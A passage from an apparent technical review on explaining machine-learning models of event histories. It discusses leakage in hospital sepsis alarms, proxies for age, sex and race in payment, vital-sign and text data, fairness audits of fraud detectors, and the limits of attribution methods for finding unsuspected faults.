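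Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prominent prediction studies based on this database and its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same stay, 37 used diagnostic codes from that stay. The 37 results were not necessarily all badly inflated, because some codes describe chronic conditions that doctors already knew about. But a model that relies on a cardiac arrest code to predict death will underestimate the risk for a new patient whose code has not been entered yet. The researchers recommend using only data that the record system had stored by the time of prediction, since other timestamps can be misleading.

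### Sepsis alarms before treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis alarm built into Epic's medical record software. The alarm's first version was a weighted sum of inputs, including antibiotics, recalculated every 20 minutes as the patient's history grew. It was not a recurrent model, but any model that scores a growing history can have the same problem.

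In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took each stay's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. They counted antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were correct |
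|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, the alarm was no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered one of these treatments or tests before the patient met the criteria, so most of the alarm's apparent accuracy came from the period after they had begun to act. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* supports this with data from two county emergency departments, where the same version's alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes.

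Leakage does not explain the whole fall. An earlier cut-off also leaves less data, and a simple comparison model without any inputs from doctors' orders fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.15, so earlier and more limited data could account for more than half of its drop. Using each stay's highest score may also have contributed, because patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within five hours, while others stayed for days and had more chances of a high score.

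A large attribution to an antibiotic order would have been a good clue that the alarm was following doctors' decisions, but it could not have shown how much of the accuracy depended on them. The cut-off measured that directly and required no access to the model's internals.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, changes the picture. It uses decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

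| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before doctors' first relevant order |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The earlier cut-off now makes little difference, so the 2024 finding does not apply to the new version. Removing every trace of treatment cannot be the reason, because *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the inputs still include medication and procedures. A cut-off also removes only the signs of suspicion that researchers list, here antibiotics, lactate tests and cultures, so a doctor's decision to order some other test could still be informative.

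The high figures also depend on counting one score per visit. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version that way, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The per-visit figure measures how well the alarm picks out patients who will develop sepsis at some point, while the per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alarm appears.

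Patients whom doctors do not suspect of having sepsis remain the most at risk. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The definition of sepsis also requires a culture and antibiotics. If doctors overlook a case and never treat it, the patient counts as free of sepsis in the data, and a correct alarm counts as false.

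This weakens the study's fairness audit, which found no major unexplained differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity. The audit compared AUROC, which can be equal across groups even when one group gets more false alarms at the threshold the hospital uses. And if doctors miss sepsis more often in one group, the recorded outcomes leave out the cases needed to detect that bias.

### What a comparison between hospitals can settle

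Comparing a model's performance across hospitals does not by itself show whether it relies on patients' condition or on local testing habits. Biology should be much the same in every hospital and testing habits differ, but the mix of patients differs too. Wong and colleagues found large differences between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. They could not attribute this to testing habits alone, because the hospitals also differed in how complex their patients' illnesses were and how often sepsis began after admission.

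Shahin and colleagues use an invented example to show that such differences can arise even when biology and the model's error rates are identical. Two hospitals use the same flag for high-risk patients. The flag is wrong for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. In both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die, compared with 20% of the others. The only difference is that 30% of patients have sepsis in one hospital and 70% in the other. Among flagged patients, 67.6% die in the first hospital and 77.3% in the second, because a larger share of the first hospital's flags are false. Someone who saw only the flags and deaths could wrongly attribute the difference in deaths to the quality of care.

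They also proved that equal results across hospitals do not show that a model relies on biology, because differences in patients and in care can cancel each other out. A comparison between hospitals can therefore refute a specific set of assumptions but cannot prove that a model is free of this fault.

Better evidence requires a change in how hospitals collect data. If a hospital measured lactate in every patient who arrived during a certain month, having a result would no longer depend on a doctor's suspicion. Developers could then compare the model's scores with the lactate levels of patients whom doctors would not normally test, including those in groups that usually get fewer tests.

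## Words and behaviour that stand in for a protected attribute

A model can infer a protected attribute, at least partly, from a proxy even after the attribute is removed from its inputs. This can happen when a bank deletes the age column from its takeover detector, or when a hospital withholds race from a model that predicts complications. For instance, the number of blood tests in a patient's record could be a proxy for race if doctors test one group less often than another.

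A proxy can do harm even if it doesn't reveal anyone's age or race with certainty. If a detector gives higher scores to people who shop the way older people tend to, older clients will score higher on average, and a 30-year-old with the same habits will score higher too. But a client's history can also reveal a trait that the model doesn't use, so finding a proxy in the data doesn't by itself show that the model is biased.

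### Twenty small signs

The textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives occupation as an example of a proxy for gender. It also notes that several features that each only slightly predict a trait may predict it accurately together. Event histories contain many proxies of this second kind because every event can add another weakly predictive feature.

Suppose half of a bank's clients are over 65, and a client makes 20 purchases, each of a kind that is 1.25 times as common among older clients as among younger ones. If the purchases are independent within each age group, each one multiplies the odds that the client is over 65 by 1.25:

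| Purchases | Odds | Probability that the client is over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 75% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 90% |
| 20 | 86.7 | 99% |

Suppose a model's score is this probability. All 20 purchases affect the score in the same way, so each has a Shapley value of 0.49 divided by 20, or about 0.024. A method that removes one purchase at a time would give each only about 0.003, because the other 19 still give a probability of 98.6%. If the model also added 0.15 for a new device, the device would rank first and no purchase would stand out.

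Adding up the attributions helps less here than it did for the copies of a client's age, because the attributions of the 20 purchases add up to a large attribution for "type of shop", which looks like a legitimate input for a fraud detector.

Real histories reveal less than this, because older clients also make purchases that are more typical of younger people. Suppose there are only two kinds of shop, and older clients choose the first kind 60% of the time and younger clients 40%. Guessing a client's age group from the kind they choose more often is right 60% of the time after one purchase, 81% after 20 and 99.8% after 200. The figures for long histories are too optimistic because people have habits, and a fiftieth visit to the same garden centre adds little information to the first few.

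### Age and sex in card payments

Babaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Event sequence metric learning*, measured how much real card histories reveal. One dataset had 44 million transactions by 50,000 people, about 880 each, and included only each transaction's date, type and amount. The researchers knew the age group of 30,000 of these people. The other had 6.8 million transactions by 15,000 people, and the researchers knew the sex of 8,400 of them.

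Their method, now called CoLES, first trains a network without any information about age or sex. It cuts each client's history into slices and reduces each slice to a list of 256 numbers. Training then brings slices from the same client closer together and pushes slices from different clients apart. If D is the distance between two slices, the loss is

- ½ D² if they come from the same client
- ½ max(0, m − D)² if they come from different clients

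where m is the distance beyond which different clients are far enough apart. A separate model then predicts age group or sex from the numbers. *Uniting contrastive and generative learning for event sequences models* (2024) notes that the four age groups are the same size, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Age group: accuracy | Sex: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on about 1,000 totals | 62.6% | 0.875 |
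| Network trained directly on the labels | 63.1% | 0.871 |
| Decision trees on the 256 numbers | 63.9% | 0.872 |
| CoLES network with further training on the labels | 64.3% | 0.888 |

The third row matters most for a bank. Nobody trained the network to detect age, but age helps distinguish one client's spending from another's, so the 256 numbers contain information about it. A fraud detector that uses such a summary as input therefore has information about age even if the bank has deleted the age column. Babaev and colleagues recommend these summaries partly for privacy, because nobody can reconstruct the exact transactions from them. That may be true, but the summaries reveal a client's age group at least as well as 1,000 hand-made totals do.

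Purchase totals predicted age and sex almost as well as the networks did. Most of the information about age and sex therefore seems to lie in what people buy and how much they spend, rather than in the order of their purchases. A bank that still uses decision trees on totals is also giving its model stand-ins for age and sex.

At 64% accuracy, the best model also put more than a third of people in the wrong age group, despite having hundreds of transactions for each person. This is far from the near-certainty in the invented examples, but it is still enough to produce a difference between groups. A detector that treats a predicted age group as a risk would raise scores mostly for people who belong to that group.

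### Race in four vital signs

Measurements that seem unrelated to a protected attribute can still act as a proxy for it. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the recorded race of intensive-care patients from their heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level during the first 24 hours. They compared 844 Black patients with 844 White patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness.

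The two groups had nearly the same typical vital signs, with a median heart rate of 87 for Black patients and 84 for White patients, and a median breathing rate of 19 for both. A clinician could not tell a patient's race from such numbers. Yet decision trees that used the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of each vital sign predicted race with an AUROC of 0.74 and classified about two in three patients correctly.

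Shapley values for this model pointed to the oxygen level measured by pulse oximetry, in which a sensor estimates oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin colour can affect the reading. The researchers tested this lead by comparing the sensor with measurements from a tube in an artery, which do not depend on skin colour:

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.74 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen from the skin sensor | 0.72 |
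| Heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen from the artery | 0.60 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure from an arm cuff | 0.64 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure from the artery | 0.63 |
| Only how often staff took measurements | 0.57 |

The explanation was useful here because the researchers could replace the suspicious measurement with a better one. The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 is good evidence that the sensor reveals race. The sensor is not the only source of information about race, though, since a model that used only the more reliable invasive measurements still had an AUROC of 0.64. The researchers could not identify the source of the rest, but they mention that the score they used to match patients by severity may not measure severity equally well for all groups.

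These models used 24-hour summaries and were not recurrent. A recurrent model would receive every reading, so it would have at least as much information about race. But the Shapley values explain a model trained only to predict race, so they show where race is visible in the data, not whether a medical model uses it. An auditor could explain both the race model and the medical model and look for inputs that are important in both. An input that helps to predict race and also raises a patient's risk score deserves a closer look, although the medical model may use it for sound medical reasons.

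### Deleting gender from a fraud model

Withholding the protected attribute from a model to make it fair is usually called fairness through unawareness. The course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes the belief that this works as a folk theory. Kamalaruban and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Featurespace, tested the approach in their audit of transaction-fraud models, the first published audit of its kind.

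The two synthetic datasets are Sparkov, which simulates two years of payments by 1,000 cardholders, and IBMCard, which simulates several decades of payments by 2,000 Americans. The models were decision trees, which carry no hidden state from one payment to the next.

The audit distinguished two kinds of unfairness. A bank may protect one group less well, by catching a smaller share of the fraud against its members or of the money stolen from them. It may also give one group worse service, through a higher false positive rate or a larger share of alarms that are false. With one threshold for everyone, the differences in protection between men and women were below the researchers' limit of 0.05. The differences in service exceeded that limit only when divided by the larger rate, as described earlier.

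The rarity of fraud explains why this step was necessary. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and the model catches 80 of them, with 400 false alarms. Men and women each make half of the harmless payments, but women get 300 of the false alarms:

| | Harmless payments | False alarms | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49,950 | 300 | 0.60% |
| Men | 49,950 | 100 | 0.20% |

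The plain difference in false alarm rates is 0.004. Even if women got all 400 false alarms, it would be only 0.008, so it could not reach the limit of 0.05 however unfair the model was. Dividing by the larger rate gives 0.67 for the rates in the table and 1 for the extreme case. Recall needs this correction less because it is not close to zero. If the model caught 82% of the fraud against men and 78% of the fraud against women, dividing would change the difference from 0.04 to 0.049.

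The same audit found nearly equal AUROC for men and women, above 0.9 for both. AUROC mostly reflects how the model ranks the many harmless payments, so it is a poor measure of fairness when fraud is rare.

The corrected measure can also overstate the difference between groups. If each group had about 1,000 false alarms and these were independent, chance alone would produce a corrected difference above 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Kamalaruban and colleagues averaged over ten training runs, which reduces the randomness from training but not from the test data. Their limit of 0.05 is a convention from earlier research, not a statistical test, so a result just above it would be weak evidence.

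The researchers blamed proxies when removing gender failed to fix the disparities, but they did not identify any, and there are at least two other possible explanations. The original models may have made little use of gender, in which case removing it would change little with or without proxies. The disparities may also partly reflect different rates of fraud. In the IBMCard test data, the fraud rate was about 10% lower for one gender than for the other. In Sparkov the gap was only about 2%, so this explanation is less convincing there.

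Two further tests would help decide between these explanations. Measuring the attribution to gender in the original models would show whether they used gender at all. Training a separate model to predict gender from the remaining features would show whether those features could replace it. Kamalaruban and colleagues suggest using attribution methods to find proxies in future work.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a test of whether spending data can predict customers' age group and sex. The researchers used synthetic data from Mastercard, with one row of yearly spending statistics per customer. From these statistics, they predicted whether a customer was under 40 with 72.1% accuracy and the customer's sex with 59.6% accuracy. They concluded that both traits were strongly related to the other features.

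The figures do not support this conclusion for age. The larger age group made up 72.1% of the test customers, so a model that put everyone in that group would have done just as well. The actual model nearly did this, recognising only 519 of the 55,611 customers in the smaller group. For sex, always choosing the more common answer would have been right 55.6% of the time, so there was a weak signal. The results may differ from those of Babaev and colleagues because the data were synthetic or because the model used only 20 yearly statistics. An accuracy of 72% with two unequal groups can be much weaker evidence of a proxy than 64% with four equal groups.

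The same project also added age, gender and ethnicity to a model that predicted whether a customer would start spending in a certain industry. The Alan Turing Institute describes the results as preliminary evidence that using protected attributes may improve fairness. For one industry, recall rose from 37% to 40%, but the false positive rate rose from 18% to 21% and overall accuracy fell slightly. The main change was that the model predicted purchases more often. These figures combine all customers, so they do not show whether differences between groups became smaller.

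Deleting the proxies as well as the attribute is unworkable in most cases, according to *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, partly because nobody can foresee every pattern that might reveal the attribute. In the example with 20 purchases, the bank would have to delete the purchases, which are also its evidence of fraud. Velichkovska and colleagues make the same point about vital signs, which doctors cannot do without. They suggest using data on race to check models for bias instead of trying to keep information about race out of them.

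### Gendered words in medical biographies

In text, a proxy can be a single word that anyone can recognise. *Bias in Bios* (2019) studied models that predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using a dataset of almost 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) explains that one of these models was a recurrent network with attention that processed each biography in both directions.

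The researchers removed explicit signs of gender, such as pronouns, and used attention weights to find which remaining words best predicted gender. The top five were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". They then examined how much attention the occupation model gave to each. This is the comparison suggested above for vital signs, but here a reader can understand the result immediately.

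The method has two weaknesses. Attention weights may not accurately reflect which words influenced the model's prediction, and the researchers ranked words by total attention across all biographies, which favours common words. The name of a women's college, for example, might reveal a person's gender with near certainty but still rank low because few biographies mention it.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, used relevance propagation instead. Their method explains Mamba, a state-space model that updates its hidden state like this:

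h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

A(t) controls how much of the old state the model keeps, and B(t) controls how much of the new input it adds. Both depend on the input, so the model can keep some words and ignore others.

Relevance propagation requires that the attributions add up to the model's score. A simple version multiplies each input by its gradient, but this fails in Mamba. For example, one part of the model multiplies two signals computed from the input. If the signals are 2x and 3x, the output is 6x². At x = 1 the output is 6 but the gradient is 12, so the input gets twice the credit it should. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which reduces the gradient to 6. It also treats A(t) and B(t) as constants when it passes credit back through the hidden state.

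The researchers checked faithfulness by comparing the effect of removing the least relevant words first with that of removing the most relevant words first. On medical biographies with the smallest model, MambaLRP scored 3.9, the next-best method 3.1 and the simple gradient version 0.2, where higher is better.

They then took the five most relevant tokens in biographies of surgeons and nurses and calculated what share were gendered words:

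| Model | Surgeon | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| T5 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 0.009 | 0.058 |
| Mamba, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.001 | 0.042 |

A share of 0.24 means that the top five words for a nurse included more than one gendered word on average. The smaller Mamba model had about one gendered word in the top five for every three or four biographies, all of them female. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the Mamba models depend less on gendered words than the other three models, and the larger Mamba model least of all.

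The difference from GPT-2 is large, but RoBERTa and the smaller Mamba model have almost the same shares. The figures for GPT-2, T5 and RoBERTa come from a study by Eberle and colleagues that predates MambaLRP and so used a different explanation method, which may account for part of the difference between models. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish that larger models are less biased.

A count of the top five words can also miss a proxy. If "she" occurs ten times in a biography, each occurrence may have too little relevance to reach the top five even if their total relevance is large, just as copies of a client's age can be missing from a list of cells. The shares also do not measure how often the models mistake female surgeons for nurses, which is the bias that would matter to the people concerned.

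### Switching off features by hand

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) measured errors by gender and let people change the model. They trained convolutional networks to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies. Each network reduced a biography to 30 learned features, each of which responded to certain short phrases. The researchers used relevance propagation to identify these phrases and displayed them in one word cloud per feature.

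Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose "surgeon", "nurse" or "could be either". The instructions told them not to treat gendered words as evidence for an occupation. If the majority's answer did not match the way the network used the feature, the researchers switched the feature off:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f is the list of 30 features, W holds each feature's weight for each occupation, b is a constant for each occupation, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Q starts as a table of ones, and setting a feature's column to zero removes that feature's influence. The researchers then retrained only the final layer.

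They measured bias by adding up how far the error rates for men and for women were from the overall rate. If the overall false positive rate were 5%, with 3% for men and 9% for women, the false positive gap would be 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. They also tried the method on an abusive-language detector whose training data associated women with abuse.

| Task and features switched off | False positive gap | False negative gap | F1 |
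|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: none | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Surgeon or nurse: chosen by the crowd | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Surgeon or nurse: all with prominent gendered words | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive language: none | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive language: chosen by the crowd | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive language: all with gendered words | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

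For the biographies, switching off the features the crowd chose more than halved the false negative gap and slightly reduced performance. But the workers kept features that responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", because "surgical" is evidence for a surgeon. A single annotator then applied a stricter rule and switched off every feature with prominent gendered words. This removed 12 features on average, compared with about 11 for the crowd, and reduced both gaps further. The improvement therefore depended more on which features people removed than on how many.

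For abusive language, the crowd workers' choices increased the bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept them because the abuse was relevant. The stricter rule reduced the bias slightly but removed 18 of the 30 features and lowered F1 by 0.04. A feature that combines a legitimate sign with a proxy is hard to repair by switching it on or off, even when people can see exactly what it responds to.

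All of these results are for convolutional networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tested a recurrent network, an LSTM that read in both directions, but only in a preliminary experiment on product and restaurant reviews that did not measure bias. Workers rated the features from their word clouds, and the researchers then switched off ten at a time. If the ratings were good, removing the best-rated features should have done the most damage. The table gives F1 for restaurant reviews:

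| Features switched off | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.799 |
| Ten best-rated | 0.676 | 0.798 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten worst-rated | 0.743 | 0.793 |

The ratings worked as expected for the convolutional network, but removing the best-rated features from the recurrent network made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the word clouds did not describe the recurrent features accurately. Each feature needed two clouds, one for words that raised it and one for words that lowered it, and each cloud contained only the top three words from each text. A cloud of separate words can show the phrase of two to four words that a convolutional feature responds to, but not all the preceding text that a recurrent feature can depend on. The recurrent network also had many redundant features, so the remaining ones may have compensated for those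 switched off.

### Why words are easier to judge than sensor values

People who read "husband" in a biography can tell that it should not affect whether a model classifies someone as a surgeon, without statistics on how often the word occurs in men's and women's biographies. The connection between race or age and an oxygen level of 98 or a payment to a garden centre appears only when someone compares many people. Even then, an expert may be unable to say whether there is a good reason for the model to use it.

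Words are also easier to change in a test than behaviour. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences. The male version of "She touches the heart of her aunt", for example, is about a man and his uncle. Only the gendered words differ between versions, so a model that identifies the gender should rely on those words and a good explanation should highlight them. Nobody can do the same with a bank history. Changing a client's age to 35 is easy, but changing the purchases to match would be guesswork, because nobody knows what the same client would have bought at that age.

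Wilming and colleagues applied this test to BERT, a pretrained language model, and found that explanations matched the gendered words better when more of the model was retrained, especially the layers that represent individual words. BERT may have learned stereotypes from its original training texts, such as associating certain roles with men. If it still relied on them, the benchmark would count an explanation that highlighted a role as wrong even though the explanation was faithful to the model.

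Some proxies in text are as hard to notice as those in sensor readings. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) found that models could predict patients' race from nursing notes even after the researchers had removed explicit mentions of it. References to bruising, redness or paleness of the skin strongly predicted that a patient was White, which makes sense because these signs are easier to see on light skin. Other predictors were less obvious. In several notes, adding a positive description of the patient's family changed one model's prediction from Black to White. A nurse reading such a note would see only a kind remark about the family, because the connection with race shows only across many notes.

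## Whether explanations can find a fault nobody suspects

Researchers were already looking for most of the faults described so far. Those who studied the metal press knew that speed left a trace in the curve, and those who studied nursing notes were looking for signs of race. Confirming a suspected fault is much easier than discovering an unsuspected one. An analyst who suspects that a detector overreacts to a changed phone number can pick histories that contain such a change and check how much credit the explanations give it. An analyst who doesn't suspect the fault has to notice something odd in the explanations without knowing what to look for.

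The age finding in the takeover study falls between the two. Nobody had planted the fault, and the attribution came before the audit. But age was a named feature near the top of a list, and bank staff know that treating clients differently by age is suspect. A fault that didn't correspond to a named feature would have been harder to recognise.

### Planted signals

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspects. They trained image networks to judge a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

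They then added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If this moved more than 85% of them into the class with the signal, they counted the network as faulty. A sound network was one where each signal moved fewer than 10%. They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Attribution maps highlight the pixels that mattered.
- Concept activation measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as "wrist", that the user defines by collecting example images.
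- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the result for a given image.

When the user knew the signal, all three methods could help. Maps of tagged images highlighted the tag, concept activation detected the tag once someone had collected examples of it, and the ranking for a tagged image contained more tagged training images. Maps and concept activation worked poorly on the blur. Each success depended on a choice that only someone who suspected the signal would make, such as picking a tagged image to explain.

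To imitate a user who did not know the signal, the researchers compared maps from faulty and sound networks on images without it. On hand X-rays, one method's maps had a similarity of 0.75, where 1 means identical, so they gave little sign of the fault. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers consider weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. But an engineer who receives a single network has no sound one to compare it with, and an unusual map of an untagged image does not show that the problem is a tag.

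The maps also raised false alarms. This table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
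| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the sound network than in the faulty one. Some of this highlighting may be accurate, because the tag could have shifted the sound network's scores while rarely changing its answer. But a user who saw the highlighted tag would suspect the wrong network.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and only some participants received a warning about possible false signals. The table gives the median answers:

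| Explanation | Not warned: sound | Not warned: faulty | Warned: sound | Warned: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that explanations were ineffective for people without a warning, since no such group clearly rejected a faulty model. The medians are slightly more favorable to explanations, because unwarned people who had maps or concept activation rated the faulty classifier one point below the sound one. But warned people with no explanation rated the faulty classifier one point higher than the sound one, so a difference of this size may mean little. A 3 is also only the middle of the scale, and such a rating is unlikely to stop a company from using a model.

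### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They first criticised the similarity scores using a toy task, for which they constructed ideal maps that revealed the fault and maps of pure noise. On images without the signal, the score comparing faulty and sound models was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, although only the ideal maps contained any information.

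Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They used explanations from 70 of each to teach the classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ranges cover the three signals:

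| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (rendered objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier identified a faulty network at least 98% of the time from maps of images that had no planted signal and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of the fault in these maps.

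The two papers agree about people and differ mainly in what they count as success. Adebayo and colleagues wanted a person to notice the fault, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanation contained any trace of it. The Cardozo classifier also had help that a real auditor would lack, because it learned from 70 networks with the same planted stripe as the test networks. Anyone who can plant the stripe already knows about it, so the result is closer to confirmation than to discovery, even though the paper's title refers to unknown correlations.

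A bank could plant many kinds of fault in copies of its detector, train a classifier on all but one kind, and test it on the kind left out. If the classifier succeeded, it might also recognise a fault nobody had thought of. The published experiments trained and tested each classifier on the same signal, so they do not show whether a classifier can recognise a kind of fault it was not trained on.

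### From images to sequences

Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings on images extend to time series. One part should, because an explanation can only highlight what is in the input, whether that is an image or a time series. If a detector overreacts to changed phone numbers and none of the histories an analyst reviews contains such a change, no attribution will point to it.

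Signals without a visible location, such as blur in a photograph, are probably a bigger problem in sequences than in images. Examples in sequences include the length of a history, the order of events, a gap and a constant hum. People also find most series harder to read than photographs, so they are less likely to notice a pattern they don't already suspect.

Unlike pixels, which have no meaning by themselves, the columns in a bank's table have names. An analyst can therefore see directly that an attribution for a whole feature refers to "age" or "failed logins", and 43 names are quick to read. This makes finding an unsuspected fault in a single named feature more realistic than the image experiments suggest, but it does not help with a fault spread over many purchases that each look harmless.

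An audio experiment supports the more hopeful view for faults that people can recognise. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise emotion in speech, using recordings with planted coughs. The explanations located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5, and the paper argues that they would have exposed the problem to a developer who knew nothing about it. This is plausible, since anyone can recognise a cough, but the researchers knew where the coughs were and did not test uninformed listeners. The explanation of a model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance. The paper attributes this to the unfamiliar sound slightly affecting that model's scores, so a highlighted cough would not have proved that a model had learned a shortcut.

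### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Naming the feature is not always enough either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the baseline. Linearity requires that, in a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

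The theorem is about how the score responds when one feature changes within a chosen range, such as five years either side of a client's age. It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in the range and some values beyond it, and the baseline includes a value outside the range.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

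Under these assumptions, any behaviour inside the range is compatible with any attribution. Here are four invented detectors that use only the client's age. The client is 71 and the baseline is an average age of 45:

| Detector | Score at 45 | Score at 71 | Score at 76 | Attribution to age | Do five more years matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | no |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
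| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | no |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |

With one feature, the attribution is the score at 71 minus the score at 45. It contains no information about the score at 76, so neither an attribution of 0 nor one of 0.2 shows whether five more years would change the score.

If an analyst's rule for using attributions to decide whether the score responds to a feature flags each responsive model with a probability of at least 90%, it also flags at least one unresponsive model with a probability of at least 90%. The rule is "no better than guessing" in the sense that flagging 90% of models at random, without computing any attributions, gives the same guarantee.

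This describes the worst case, and the models that banks train may be better behaved. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems on average. For a simple family of one-variable curves drawn at random, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The main results used changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, and changes from 1% to 50% gave similar results. None of the datasets contained event histories.

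Their advice is to define the question exactly and then answer it by running the model on changed inputs. For a single feature, they proved that n random queries detect a responsive model with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change made to the feature, ε is the smallest change in the score that matters, and L is the most that the score can change per unit of the feature. The test never flags a model that does not respond. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five queries give a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply when several features can change together, and for ten features the researchers estimate about 20,000 queries. Direct questioning is therefore an excellent way to confirm a suspicion about one feature but an expensive way to search for an unknown combination.

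### Whether this undermines the age finding

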